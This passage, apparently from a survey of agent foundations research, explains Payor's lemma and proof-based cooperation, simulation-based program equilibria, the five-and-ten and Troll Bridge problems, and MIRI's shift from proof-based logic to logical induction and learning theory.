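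If action 1 is defection, the agent's comparison program E outputs 1 with probability (1/3 + 1)/2 = 2/3. This is above one half for every value of q, so the oracle always answers "yes" and the agent defects. An exact copy of the agent also defects, so each gets a payoff of 1.

Another reflective oracle would not change this, so the agents would need a different rule. Each could use the oracle to find out how likely the other is to cooperate, then cooperate with the same probability. But two agents that copy each other this way can settle on any probability from 0 to 1, and the oracle determines which. *Cooperative Oracles* considers oracles that lead to Pareto optimal outcomes, in which no agent could do better without another doing worse. A game can have many such outcomes, and the theory does not determine which one results.

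### Payor's lemma

A result by James Payor offers another route to cooperation:

If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

Löb's theorem assumes that a proof of x would make x true. Payor's lemma assumes that x is true if the theory can prove □x → x, its own soundness about x. The proof takes six lines:

| Line | What the theory proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | if x is true, anything implies it |
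| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | necessitation and distributivity, from line 1 |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | the assumption of the lemma |
| 4 | □x → x | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | necessitation, from line 4 |
| 6 | x | lines 5 and 3 |

Line 4 is the assumption of Löb's theorem, so the proof could end there by citing that theorem. Payor instead uses his own assumption a second time, so his proof doesn't need the self-referring sentence L or internal necessitation, both of which Löb's proof uses.

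In 2022 Critch and colleagues conjectured that no sentence like L is needed to prove Löb's theorem itself. Payor's lemma does not settle that conjecture, because it avoids L by requiring x to have the right kind of self-reference already.

For proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), the lemma establishes nothing that Löb's theorem cannot, because Löb's theorem makes □(□x → x) equivalent to □x, so the two results have equivalent assumptions. But the lemma relies on fewer rules, so it might still hold when the box stands for something other than proof.

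### A group that checks itself

Critch used the lemma in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) to show how a group of agents can cooperate. Let A, B and C be the statements that each of three agents cooperates, and let E be the statement that all three do. The agents may use different proof systems, as long as each includes PA. Write □_A x for "agent A's system proves x", and □_E x for "all three systems prove x". The theorem assumes that each agent follows this rule:

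- ⊢ □_A(□_E E → E) → A
- ⊢ □_B(□_E E → E) → B
- ⊢ □_C(□_E E → E) → C

Each agent cooperates if it can prove "if we can all prove that we will all cooperate, then we will". It follows that Peano arithmetic (PA) proves E, the statement that all the agents cooperate.

If all three systems prove □_E E → E, all three agents cooperate, so ⊢ □_E(□_E E → E) → E. This is the assumption of Payor's lemma with E in place of x, so ⊢ E. Critch counts about six lines of logic in this proof, compared with about 18 in one that first proves Löb's theorem.

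One reader worried about a side effect of the rule. In classical logic, "if we can all prove E, then E" is true whenever E has no proof. An agent that could prove there was no proof of E would therefore cooperate, even with a program that always defects. This cannot happen if the agents reason in PA, because to prove that some sentence has no proof, PA would have to prove its own consistency, which it cannot do. Payor replied that the construction may work only because two oddities cancel out.

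Payor's own *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023) has a still simpler case with two agents:

- A cooperates if □(□A → B).
- B cooperates if □A, which makes it a FairBot.

B's code makes □A → B provable, so A cooperates. A's cooperation is then provable, so B cooperates too. For larger groups, Payor suggests a shared process, X, that everyone trusts. X activates if it can prove that its provable activation would make everyone cooperate, and each member cooperates if X provably activates. This puts the reasoning in one place, but he warns that it is open to manipulation if nobody checks X properly.

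Payor had hoped to find something more general than Löb's theorem. After writing down these constructions, he noticed that the same device could prove the theorem, and wrote that they might be "more like Löb than I thought".

### A new proof about an old program

A program that cooperates exactly when □(□A → B) behaves just like FairBot. If PA proves B, it also proves □A → B, so the program cooperates. Conversely, if the program cooperates, it does so because PA proves □A → B, and PA can prove that this proof exists by internal necessitation. PA then proves both □A and □A → B, so it proves B. *Is there only one FairBot?* also treats the two definitions as equivalent.

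*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) argues that Payor's version is still easier to understand. It uses Kripke semantics in a slightly more general form than the numbered levels that decide matches between modal agents. Some worlds can see others, and □x is true in a world if x is true in every world visible from it. Suppose A and B both use Payor's rule, and suppose that A defects:

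1. A's rule requires a proof of □A → B. Since A defects, this statement must fail in some visible world. In that world, □A is true and B defects.
2. B follows the same rule, so the world in step 1 can see another in which □B is true and A defects.
3. But □A is true in the world in step 1, so A cooperates in every world visible from it. This contradicts step 2.

So A must cooperate, and by the same argument so must B. We can read the world in step 1 as A imagining B, and the world in step 2 as that imagined B imagining A. This argument goes two worlds deep, while the same method went four deep with the usual definition of FairBot.

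The simplicity did not extend to other programs. The post proposed a version of PrudentBot that would test how its opponent responds to provable cooperation and to provable defection. In the discussion below the post, its author conceded that the proposal fails, because establishing that FairBot would defect in the second case requires an assumption of consistency, as it did in the original PrudentBot. A July 2026 follow-up is titled *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot*.

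### Belief in place of proof

In March 2023 Abram Demski asked whether the lemma survives when the box means belief. In *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023), □x means that x has a probability above some constant between 0 and 1. Take the constant to be 0.9, and write P(x) for the probability of x. Demski assumes two rules:

- If ⊢ x, then ⊢ P(x) = 1.
- If ⊢ x → y, then ⊢ P(x) ≤ P(y).

The first rule gives necessitation. The second gives **weak distributivity**, which means that if ⊢ x → y, then ⊢ □x → □y. If y is true whenever x is true, and x has a probability above 0.9, then y does too.

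Weak distributivity requires a proof of the implication, so it avoids the accumulation of doubt that makes ordinary distributivity fail for beliefs. Payor's proof uses distributivity only in line 2, to get from belief in x to belief in "□x → x". Line 1 already proves that x implies "□x → x". If "both agents cooperate" has a probability of 92 per cent, for example, then "if the agents believe that both cooperate, then both cooperate" has a probability of at least 92 per cent. The other lines of the proof do not change.

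| Ingredient | Löb's theorem | Payor's lemma | Payor's lemma for beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Necessitation** | needed | needed | needed |
| **Distributivity** | needed | needed | only the weak form |
| **Internal necessitation** | needed | not needed | not needed |
| **A specially built sentence L** | needed | not needed | not needed |

Demski proved that the lemma follows from his two rules, but not that the rules belong to a good theory of probability. The rules alone are trivially consistent, because giving every sentence probability 1, even a contradiction, satisfies them. A sensible theory would also give contradictions probability 0 and obey the usual addition law. Demski was unsure whether the rules would still be consistent with these requirements added, because the theory would have to prove facts about its own probabilities. He conjectured that some form of the lemma holds in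 many theories of self-referential probability.

The axioms that Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb had published in 2022 appear to resolve the doubt about consistency. They are consistent, and they support both of Demski's rules. If x → y is provable, it has probability 1, so y is at least as probable as x by the ordinary laws of probability. The axioms cannot accommodate a principle much like internal necessitation, but Payor's lemma does not need one.

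### A claim about the 2013 logic

Yudhister Kumar, whom Demski mentored in a summer fellowship, looked for a suitable theory elsewhere. In November 2023, he argued in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* that the 2013 probabilistic logic satisfies necessitation and weak distributivity. Since that logic is consistent, the lemma would hold in it. Kumar then gave a version of Critch's theorem in which each agent has its own threshold. All the agents cooperate if each follows a rule like Critch's, with the group's belief measured by the highest threshold.

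Kumar's argument treats "x is provable" and "x has probability 1" as interchangeable. As one reader objected, they are not equivalent in the 2013 logic, which gives probability 1 to the false sentence "my probability is below 1". The objection defeats the argument as Kumar wrote it. If we replace "provable" with "has probability 1" throughout, the lemma can show at most that the group's cooperation has probability 1, which in this logic does not guarantee that the group cooperates. Kumar later added a note that his framing was "somewhat confused and should not be taken literally", though he still stood by some of the intuitions.

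The discussion of his post also covered unreliable agents. Suppose that each of three agents cooperates with a probability of 90 per cent when its test succeeds. Even if their failures never overlap, the chance that all three cooperate is at least 70 per cent. If the agents follow suitably weakened rules, the lemma shows that the probability they assign to cooperation exceeds a threshold just under 70 per cent. Whether they actually cooperate that often depends on how good their probabilities are.

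### The trouble with DefectBot

The probabilistic lemma does not yet give us a good player of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose an agent follows Critch's rule with belief in place of proof, so it cooperates whenever it gives "if E has a probability above 0.9, then E" a probability above 0.9. Its opponent is DefectBot, and E is the statement that both cooperate. With the ordinary laws of probability, the following happens:

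1. DefectBot always defects, so the theory proves that E is false.
2. The theory therefore proves that E has probability 0.
3. So "E has a probability above 0.9" is provably false, which makes "if E has a probability above 0.9, then E" provably true.
4. This last statement has probability 1, so the agent cooperates. It gets 0 and DefectBot gets 3.

With proofs, the argument stops at step 3 because PA cannot prove that E has no proof. A probabilistic theory that has proved E false can rule out high confidence in E. This ability makes Löb's theorem fail for beliefs. That failure removes one obstacle to self-trust, but it also lets DefectBot exploit the agent.

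The agent could add a second test, such as requiring that E have a probability above 0.9. That would protect it from DefectBot, but two copies of the agent could then defect because each expected the other to, which was the original problem. A useful rule has to prevent cooperation with DefectBot but preserve the argument for mutual cooperation.

*Comparing Payor & Löb* identifies another gap. Critch's rule is for a game in which everyone already knows which action counts as cooperating. An agent that acts on proofs can use Löb's theorem more generally. It can search for proofs of what each action leads to, then take the action with the best result. Demski looked for a similar procedure based on Payor's lemma, but by November 2025 had not found one that works with beliefs instead of proofs. LessWrong's reference page *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes probabilistic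 cooperation as something that would follow "if it works out".

### Running the other program

A simpler way to cooperate without proofs is to run the opponent's code and see what it does. But if two programs both do this and copy the result, neither finishes.

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) solved this with a small change. His program cooperates immediately with a small probability, ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. He compares it to Tit for Tat, which also starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent.

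Let ε be 0.05, and suppose that two copies play each other. The first has a 5 per cent chance of cooperating immediately. Otherwise it simulates the second, which follows the same rule and may simulate the first, and so on. The average number of nested simulations is 0.95/0.05, or 19. The chance of 50 or more is about 8 per cent, but the chance that the chain never ends is zero. The last program in the chain cooperates and every earlier one copies that move, so the two players always cooperate, however small ε is.

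We can also check that neither player gains by submitting something else. If an opponent cooperates with probability q, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability 0.05 + 0.95q. Every unit of probability that it cooperates is worth 2 to the opponent, and the opponent gains 1 whenever it defects. Its expected payoff is therefore

2(0.05 + 0.95q) + (1 − q) = 1.1 + 0.9q.

The opponent's expected payoff is highest when q is 1, where it equals 2, compared with 1.1 for always defecting. The program works for any ε below one half, above which the opponent does better by defecting.

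A smaller ε makes the program harder to exploit, but it also means more simulations:

| ε | Average number of simulations | DefectBot's payoff against the program |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 1.10 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.02 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 1.002 |

In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Filan (2026) called the repetition "a little bit wasteful", since the time a FairBot needs to prove cooperation does not depend on any such number. Oesterheld replied that a clever compiler could detect when both programs have this form and skip most of the work.

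The outcome still depends on the program's default. If it defected immediately with probability ε instead of cooperating, two copies would always defect. FairBot and CUPOD, the program that cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection, differ in the same way. Simulation avoids the logic of self-reference, but the programmer still has to choose whether cooperation or defection becomes self-fulfilling.

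Proof-based and probabilistic programs can also cooperate with each other. Oesterheld's program either cooperates immediately or copies its opponent's move, so a program that searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates" can find one, and both cooperate. Oesterheld told Filan that his program also cooperates with the original, proof-based FairBot.

Like FairBot, the program cooperates with CooperateBot instead of exploiting it. Oesterheld is not sure that this is a mistake when a strategic thinker chose the other program. That person might choose at random between CooperateBot and a second program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. A program that exploited CooperateBot would then lose the second program's cooperation. This argument for cooperating is weaker for the many things an agent meets that nobody designed as players.

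### Which outcomes simulation can reach

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines how many of Tennenholtz's equilibria are possible without comparing the text of the programs. Oesterheld's original program falls well short of achieving them all, because it has access to only one earlier move and has trouble with more than one opponent. If each program simulates two others with probability 0.95, every simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, and the process may never end.

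Simulating one opponent at random does not solve the problem. In one of their examples, Players 2 and 3 can each either give everyone 3 or take 8 for themselves. Player 1 can punish one of them by transferring 3 from that player to the other. Suppose Player 1 simulates Player 2 and sees it defect. Player 2 may have defected unprovoked, or it may be reacting to a defection by Player 3 in a deeper simulation, so Player 1 can't tell which of them to punish.

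The remedy is for all the programs to read the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If there are 12, it acts as if 12 rounds of a repeated game have already taken place. It simulates those rounds by running every program with some of the first numbers removed from the list, so the simulated programs act as if they were in earlier rounds. Player 1 now has the whole history, including who defected first. The number of rounds is finite, so the simulations end.

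With this shared randomness, Cooper and colleagues proved that simulation can support any payoffs the players could reach together, provided each player gets strictly more than the others could hold them to through punishment. They also proved that without shared randomness, simulation-based programs cannot achieve all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem. It is still unknown exactly which equilibria are possible in that case.

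They did recover a general theorem that doesn't require shared randomness, for games in which each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, whatever the others do. The Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs is such a game.

These results are proved and the programs are easy to write, whereas the probabilistic version of Payor's lemma still lacks a satisfactory agent. Cooper and colleagues also point out that simulation works on programs that are hard to analyse, such as large neural networks, where it may be impossible to prove anything useful. But the simulating program needs enough computing power to run its opponent, perhaps many times, and the opponent has to stop. A proof can sometimes establish what a program will do without running it.

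## Judging actions one will not take

An agent can use proof or simulation to predict what another program will do. To choose well, it must also estimate what would follow from actions it will end up rejecting. The standard illustration is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. Vladimir Slepnev's forum post *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that an agent that acts on proofs can get even this choice wrong.

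### A proof that makes itself true

In the version in *Embedded Agency*, the agent looks for a proof that the $5 bill leads to more money than the $10 bill. It takes the $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the $10. Let S be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". The trouble arises as follows:

1. Suppose Peano arithmetic (PA) proves S. With enough time to search, the agent finds a proof and takes the $5.
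2. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It does not take the $10, so the second half of S is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
4. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □S → S. By Löb's theorem, it proves S.

The agent therefore takes the $5. Researchers call this a spurious proof, although it contains no error. S is true because the agent acts on it, so further thought will not expose a mistake.

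An agent that searches for proofs from shortest to longest and acts on the first one it finds would take the $10 here, because the direct proof is very short. But the direct proof gets longer as the world becomes harder to predict, while a spurious proof may not have to account for the world's complications. Slepnev's agent fails in another way. It acts on a proof from outside once it has checked that the proof is valid, so a malicious supplier can give it a spurious one.

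Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, explained why Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent avoids the 5-and-10 problem. The agent has to prove only that if it takes its chosen action, it achieves the goal, and the "if" part is true because it does take that action. An agent that accepts any utility of at least 7 avoids the problem for the same reason. But an agent that abandons a default action only for something provably better is vulnerable, because it has to prove what the default would have led to.

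One repair is the chicken rule: if the agent proves that it will not take some action, it immediately takes that action. PA can prove that taking the $10 yields $10. If PA could also prove S, it could prove that the agent does not take the $10. The agent would then take the $10, so PA would have proved a falsehood. Therefore, if PA is sound, it cannot prove S.

The rule keeps the agent from knowing its own choice, but it does not explain what it means to suppose something logically impossible. Soares and Fallenstein argued in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that a decision theory for agents embedded in their environment needs an account of such suppositions.

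### Estimates for rare actions

An agent that is slightly unsure what it will do can calculate an expected utility for every action without dividing by zero, but the results may still be useless for choosing between actions. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that nearly always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent expects damaged circuits to cause many other problems, so it judges going right to be terrible. If this is its only reason for going left, it has never considered where the right path leads.

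Small errors also matter more for rare actions. The expected utility given an action is the part of overall expected utility that comes from cases where the agent takes it, divided by the probability of those cases. Suppose the $10 bill has utility 1, the $5 bill has utility 0.5, and the agent takes the $10 with probability 0.001. The numerator for the $10 should then be 0.001. If a logical inductor's prices put it at 0.0004, the estimate for the $10 is 0.4, and the agent prefers the $5. At a probability of one half, the same error would change the estimate by only about 0.001. *Musings on Exploration* (2018) cites a theorem showing that the error in such estimates grows as the probability shrinks.

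Experience may not correct the error. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes a market in which one trader starts with most of the wealth. This trader bets that the $10 bill will turn out to be worth almost nothing if the agent takes it. The bet makes the agent take the $5 instead, which voids the bet, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round.

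This example is weaker than it first appeared. Sam Eisenstat replied to Garrabrant that an inductor could handle it by obeying the basic laws of logic and giving probability 1 to whatever has a proof, since the value of each bill is easy to prove. He saw the example as illustrating harder problems, in which the agent has too little time to prove what its actions lead to. *Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) found that the argument behind the example fails even for the standard algorithm. Once a proof of the $10 bill's value appears, another trader can bet on that value without risk, in amounts large enough to overwhelm the rich trader. The post still suggests that an unusual order of proofs could steer an inductor towards either bill.

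### Exploration and its costs

The usual fix is to make the agent try every action occasionally. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes any action whose probability falls below a small number ε, such as 1 per cent. Bets about the $10 bill are then sometimes settled, and the agent learns to take the bill in all but a fraction ε of rounds.

Exploration is dangerous when some actions are disastrous. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Abram Demski notes that an exploring agent with a button that destroys the world would eventually press it. One reader of *Musings on Exploration* replied that an inductor can learn mainly from the exploration of similar but simpler agents, so any one agent would rarely need to explore. The poster answered that the standard model still contains infinitely many exploration steps. An agent could instead experiment only when it expects the information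 to be worth the risk, but then it would never test a false belief that some harmless action is catastrophic.

Exploration also shows only what happens when the agent acts unexpectedly. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A theft that results from random exploration may benefit the applicant, because the interviewer could not have foreseen it, but an applicant with a settled policy of stealing would not be hired.

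In Garrabrant's example, the agent gets 5 or 10 points for the bill it takes, plus 100 times the probability its inductor gave to it taking the $5. If the exploration rate ε is 1 per cent, an agent that nearly always takes the $5 gets about 5 + 99 = 104 points in a typical round, and one that nearly always takes the $10 gets about 10 + 1 = 11. But the inductor's probability is already fixed within any round, so taking the $10 earns five points more than taking the $5. The agent sees this whenever it explores, and it settles on the $10. For the same reason, it learns to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that is trying to imitate it.

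*Predictable Exploration* describes both the chicken rule and exploration as cutting every logical link between the agent's choice and anything that predicts it. Some of those links are useful, such as the one that lets a partner predict that the agent will cooperate.

### Troll Bridge

Eisenstat found a problem in which these repairs themselves cause the failure. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow the bridge up if the agent crosses for a bad reason. What counts as a bad reason depends on the kind of agent. Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) sets out the proof-based form, and his *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) has one for logical inductors:

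| | Proof-based agent | Agent with a logical inductor |
|---|---|---|
| **Stays on its side** | 0 | 5 |
| **Crosses, and the bridge holds** | 10 | 10 |
| **Crosses, and the troll blows up the bridge** | −10 | 0 |
| **Bad reason for crossing** | PA is inconsistent | the agent was exploring |

The proof-based agent looks for proofs of what each action yields and takes the action with the best proven result. PA can reason about it as follows:

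1. Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10, and suppose the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent crosses only if it has a proof that crossing is at least as good as staying. So PA has also proved that crossing yields 10, or that it yields 0.
3. Two different results for crossing together imply that the agent does not cross. But the agent does cross, and PA can prove that too by following the agent's code. So PA is inconsistent.
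4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing yields −10.

So if PA proves that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing yields −10. The agent therefore does not cross, even though the bridge would have held if PA is consistent.

Löb's theorem fails for high probability, so one might expect an inductor to be safe. But an inductor learns from PA's theorems, and the theorem still holds for those. Demski's argument for the inductor runs:

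1. Suppose that PA's released theorems include "if I cross today, I get 0".
2. After enough time, the inductor gives proven statements a probability near 1. It then expects about 0 from crossing and 5 from staying, so the agent stays unless it is exploring.
3. So if the agent crosses, it is exploring, and the troll blows up the bridge.
4. A proof that crossing yields 0 would thus make it true that crossing yields 0. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof.

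The agent may have crossed safely thousands of times before the proof appears. After that, it crosses only when it explores, and those crossings all end badly.

Demski had not checked this sketch in detail. Paul Christiano doubted it and asked what would happen if a trader with 90 per cent of the initial wealth wanted the agent to cross. Demski replied that this trader immediately loses everything if the inductor's prices jump to certainty as soon as a proof appears. *Passing Troll Bridge* examined the standard algorithm, whose prices need not jump, and found that it apparently can also end up refusing to cross. Other traders can bet unlimited amounts on a proven statement, so the rich trader loses again.

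The post then limits how many shares a trader can buy at once. With this change, a rich enough trader seems able to keep the agent crossing on every day it does not explore. The argument relies on an unproved claim about gamblers with unequal wealth, and the post calls the solution "horribly hacky".

### Is the agent making a mistake?

Some readers of *Troll Bridge* thought that the proof-based agent reasons correctly. It would cross only if it had proved that crossing is safe, which amounts to proving its own consistency, and only an inconsistent theory can do that. Demski accepts that such an agent should not cross, because it can't take risks and can't prove the bridge safe. He objects to its certainty that the bridge would explode if it crossed.

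His case is stronger for agents that use probabilities, since they are supposed to weigh risks. Even if the explosion lost such an agent only a millionth of a point and a safe crossing gained it 10, the agent would still not cross. Demski compares its reasoning to that of a chess player who sees that risking the queen forces checkmate in four moves. The player thinks, "Only bad players risk their queen. A bad player would bungle the checkmate, so I had better not try." After a long exchange with a reader, Demski agreed that a foolish-looking move can be a reason to expect more foolish moves. But the inference is circular if the move looks foolish only because of the mistakes expected to follow it.

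Another reply is that the agent confuses what its action implies with what it causes. Someone who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge can rightly infer that its logic is inconsistent. But stepping onto the bridge does not make the logic inconsistent, so the agent should ignore this implication when it decides. Eisenstat made the same point in *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*, which describes an earlier version of the problem without the troll. He called the crucial inference "causally backwards" because it goes from an action to the proof search that produced it. Ordinary causal models let one change an event while leaving its causes alone, but Eisenstat wrote that logic did not yet have a good equivalent.

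*Musings on Exploration* argues that the test is at fault rather than the agent, because a troll can punish nearly any method of exploring, and no agent can learn cause and effect without experiments. Demski answers that an agent that learns only by trial and error can still cross if it starts out optimistic, because then it never needs to explore. By contrast, the agents in Troll Bridge refuse to cross regardless of their initial beliefs.

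If the refusal is a mistake, the decision rule should change. One option is to use an agent that does not fully defer to proofs, like the modified inductor in *Passing Troll Bridge*. Demski finds this unsatisfying because making the agent's beliefs more accurate would make its decisions worse.

Demski prefers to keep two separate estimates, one of utility given that the agent crosses, and one of what would happen if it did. He argues that they should agree in practice, because otherwise someone could offer the agent bets that it is certain to lose. But they need not agree in the hypothetical case where the Löbian argument starts. There, the agent could have a proof that crossing is bad, still estimate that it would go well, and cross for that reason. The argument's first inference then fails. As of 2021, Demski had not constructed such an agent.

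### Utility as a function of actions

The agent in Eisenstat's 2018 tiling theorem avoids the difficulty because it has a formula for the utility of its actions. It takes the $10, and it learns to cross Troll Bridge because it can calculate what crossing would have earned on days when it did not cross.

The formula also protects the agent against a kind of blackmail. A reliable predictor sends the agent a letter demanding $1000 if either a disaster has happened or the agent will pay, but not both. Once the agent has the letter, paying is good news because it implies that there was no disaster. But paying does nothing to prevent the disaster, and the formula shows that refusing leaves the agent $1000 richer.

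The formula treats everything except the agent's actions as fixed, including other people's predictions of those actions. This gives the wrong answer in Newcomb's problem. Suppose one box contains $1, and a second contains $10 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box. When the agent recalculates past rounds, taking both boxes always earns $1 more than taking only the second, so it learns to take both and gets $1 instead of $10.

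*Embedded Agency* points out that we write such formulas from outside, after dividing the world into the agent and everything else. The agent is inside the world and cannot observe that division. Demski suggests that people could supply some of the missing information by correcting an AI system's worst estimates about actions it did not take.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* tries a third approach. The agent runs its inductor briefly and uses those early prices to choose a policy, meaning a rule for turning its later prices into an action. Because it chooses before it knows much, it can take account of how others will respond to the policy. The last column of this table is counterfactual mugging with a distant digit of pi in place of the coin:

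| What the agent evaluates | Five-and-ten | Troll Bridge | Newcomb's problem | Mugging with a digit of pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Utility given each action, with exploration** | takes the $10, except when exploring | probably stays | takes both boxes if the predictor knows only what the agent knows | refuses to pay |
| **Utility as a function of actions** | takes the $10 | crosses | takes both boxes | fails |
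| **Utility given a policy chosen early** | takes the $10, except when exploring | probably stays | takes one box if the predictor can work out the policy | pays if the digit was still unknown when it chose |

Demski called policy selection "just a dirty trick", because its success depends on when the agent chooses. If the agent chooses too early, its prices are still nonsense, and if it waits too long, it already knows the digit and will not pay. He offered no principle for picking the moment. Choosing earlier does not solve Troll Bridge either. For the agent's choices to improve, the inductor has to run longer in later rounds, and eventually even the early prices reflect the proof that crossing is bad.

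## When researchers replaced one formalism with another

Researchers turned to probabilities partly to escape Löb's theorem, but in the Troll Bridge problem the theorem causes trouble even for an agent that uses logical induction. To judge whether it was reasonable to replace one formalism with another, we need to separate the reasons researchers gave at the time from those that appear only in later posts and interviews.

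### From proofs to probabilities

If anything, Löb's theorem started MIRI's work on proof-based agents rather than ending it, since researchers spent years after Yudkowsky's 2008 remark looking for ways around the problem. Soares (2016) explained in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that they had used logic because mathematicians had no better tool for handling claims such as "this program outputs 7". He thought advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, and wrote, "We're happy to use better tools as they become available".

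Earlier sources suggest that this was not just hindsight, even though Soares wrote it in the month logical induction came out and was defending MIRI's work to a funder. MIRI's 2014 agenda had already said that practical agents must eventually reason under uncertainty, and LaVictoire's remark about the streetlight dates from 2015.

One reviewer asked why MIRI didn't keep adding axioms, so that agents could build any finite number of generations of successors, or divide the agent into modules that it could improve separately. Soares replied that MIRI had tried the modular approach and quickly found that it did not help. Adding axioms helped "in a sense", but MIRI wasn't trying to get enough generations for an agent it planned to run. The researchers cared about the obstacle because it showed that their best model of abstract reasoning failed when applied to itself, and adding axioms would avoid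 the obstacle without explaining that failure.

Soares agreed with another reviewer that a principled probabilistic reasoner would probably not face the same obstacle, and pointed out that people manage to trust themselves most of the time. This remained an intuition until logical induction provided a worked-out example of such a reasoner.

Another reason to switch formalisms arose only after researchers had proved probabilistic theorems about trust. In the discussion of *Seeking Collaborators*, one participant had "lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling" because the probabilistic results seemed strong enough and their solutions looked much less suspicious. Switching meant losing the argument for cooperation through Löb's theorem, which does not carry over to uncertain beliefs.

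### Two requirements and one criterion

The 2013 probabilistic logic handled self-reference, but no program could compute it, and it still assumed logical omniscience. Other researchers looked for a good prior, meaning the probabilities a reasoner starts with. Demski's 2012 prior picks sentences at random and keeps each one that is consistent with those already kept.

Soares described a flaw in this method. PA has infinitely many axioms of induction, one for each property its language can express, and the prior treats them as independent. Even if each axiom had a probability of 99 per cent, the probability that all of them are true would be zero. The reasoner then cannot reason from the assumption that PA is true, because that would mean dividing by zero. A modified version of the prior picks programs that print endless lists of sentences, so a single program can supply all the axioms.

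A good reasoner should respect logical relationships between sentences it cannot yet prove, and it should learn frequencies, such as how often a 7 appears among the digits of pi. In April 2016, MIRI announced that it could meet these requirements only separately. The modified prior respected logical relationships and a different algorithm learned frequencies, but neither method helped with the other task.

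Frequencies had been harder to learn than one might expect. Garrabrant (2015) reported in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* that an approach modelled on Solomonoff induction failed the Benford test. To pass, a method must assign a probability of about 30 per cent to a number too large to compute beginning with a 1. The standard technique of weighting forecasters by their past success fails too. For example, answers might come in longer and longer runs, with one fair coin toss deciding all the answers in each run. After a long run of heads, the forecaster that always predicts heads has by far the best record, so the method predicts heads again with near certainty, even though the next toss is fair. Soares noted that giving older results less weight, the natural fix, also fails.

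Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction* traces his interest to June 2013, when he was looking for a way to combine the probabilities of sentences that turn out to be equivalent. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), logical induction came from his attempts to meet both requirements at once. MIRI published the requirements five months before it published a method that met them, so nobody could have chosen them to suit the result, which makes the case for logical induction unusually easy to check.

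The criterion also produced properties that MIRI had not asked for in April. The announcement listed nine in all, including accurate beliefs about the inductor's own prices and trust in its later prices. Soares, who wrote the announcement, called the algorithm "theoretical rather than practical" but was cautiously optimistic that logical inductors would improve the understanding of decision theory and counterfactuals. That hope has only partly come true, since inductors still need exploration or a formula from outside to judge actions they rarely take.

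### Kosoy's turn to learning theory

Vanessa Kosoy, who also did research for MIRI, had moved away from formal logic before logical induction came out. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, which appeared a month earlier, begins with a bet. A friend sees a car with the number plate 7614829 and offers you odds of ten to one that the number is not prime. You can't factor it in your head, but about one number in 16 of that size is prime. This one is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the chance to more than one in five, so you should take the bet. (You would lose, because the number is 271 × 28,099.)

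A calculation of known length settles this bet. The meaning of a bet on "there are no odd perfect numbers" is less clear, because finding a counterexample could take any amount of time, and a proof would convince only someone who trusted the theory behind it. A bet on the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, is even less clear, because the standard axioms neither prove nor refute it. Kosoy therefore doubted that it makes sense to assign a probability to every sentence.

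She considered families of questions drawn at random instead, such as "is this k-digit number prime?" An estimator P gives each question x a number P(x). Let a(x) be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The estimator is optimal if, for every fast rival Q,

average of (P(x) − a(x))² ≤ average of (Q(x) − a(x))² + ε(k),

where ε(k) becomes negligible as k grows. Kosoy proved that such estimates behave much like probabilities. For example, they are well calibrated under suitable conditions, and the estimates for two events that exclude each other add up.

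The approach covers fewer questions than logical induction, and optimal estimators are hard to find. Proving that one is optimal means showing that no fast program does better, which Kosoy expected to be difficult in most cases. She proved that a version with a looser error allowance exists for any family of questions, but only if the estimator receives a short hint for each level of difficulty, which a program may be unable to compute. The estimator needs no hints if a program can generate sample questions with roughly correct answers. It then tries short programs on the samples and uses the one with the smallest error, a standard idea in learning theory.

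Kosoy's objections to logical induction came later, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023):

- It guarantees good beliefs, whereas she wants guarantees about how well an agent achieves its goals.
- It gives no useful rates of convergence, and learning from theorems in a fixed order is bound to be "astronomically inefficient".
- It does not deal with computational complexity.
- It does not use what it has learned to improve the way it learns.

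These cannot have been her original reasons for leaving logic, but they help explain why she did not return to it. She gave Petillo another later reason in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, which is that recent progress in AI strongly supports the hypothesis that learning accounts for most of what we mean by thinking.

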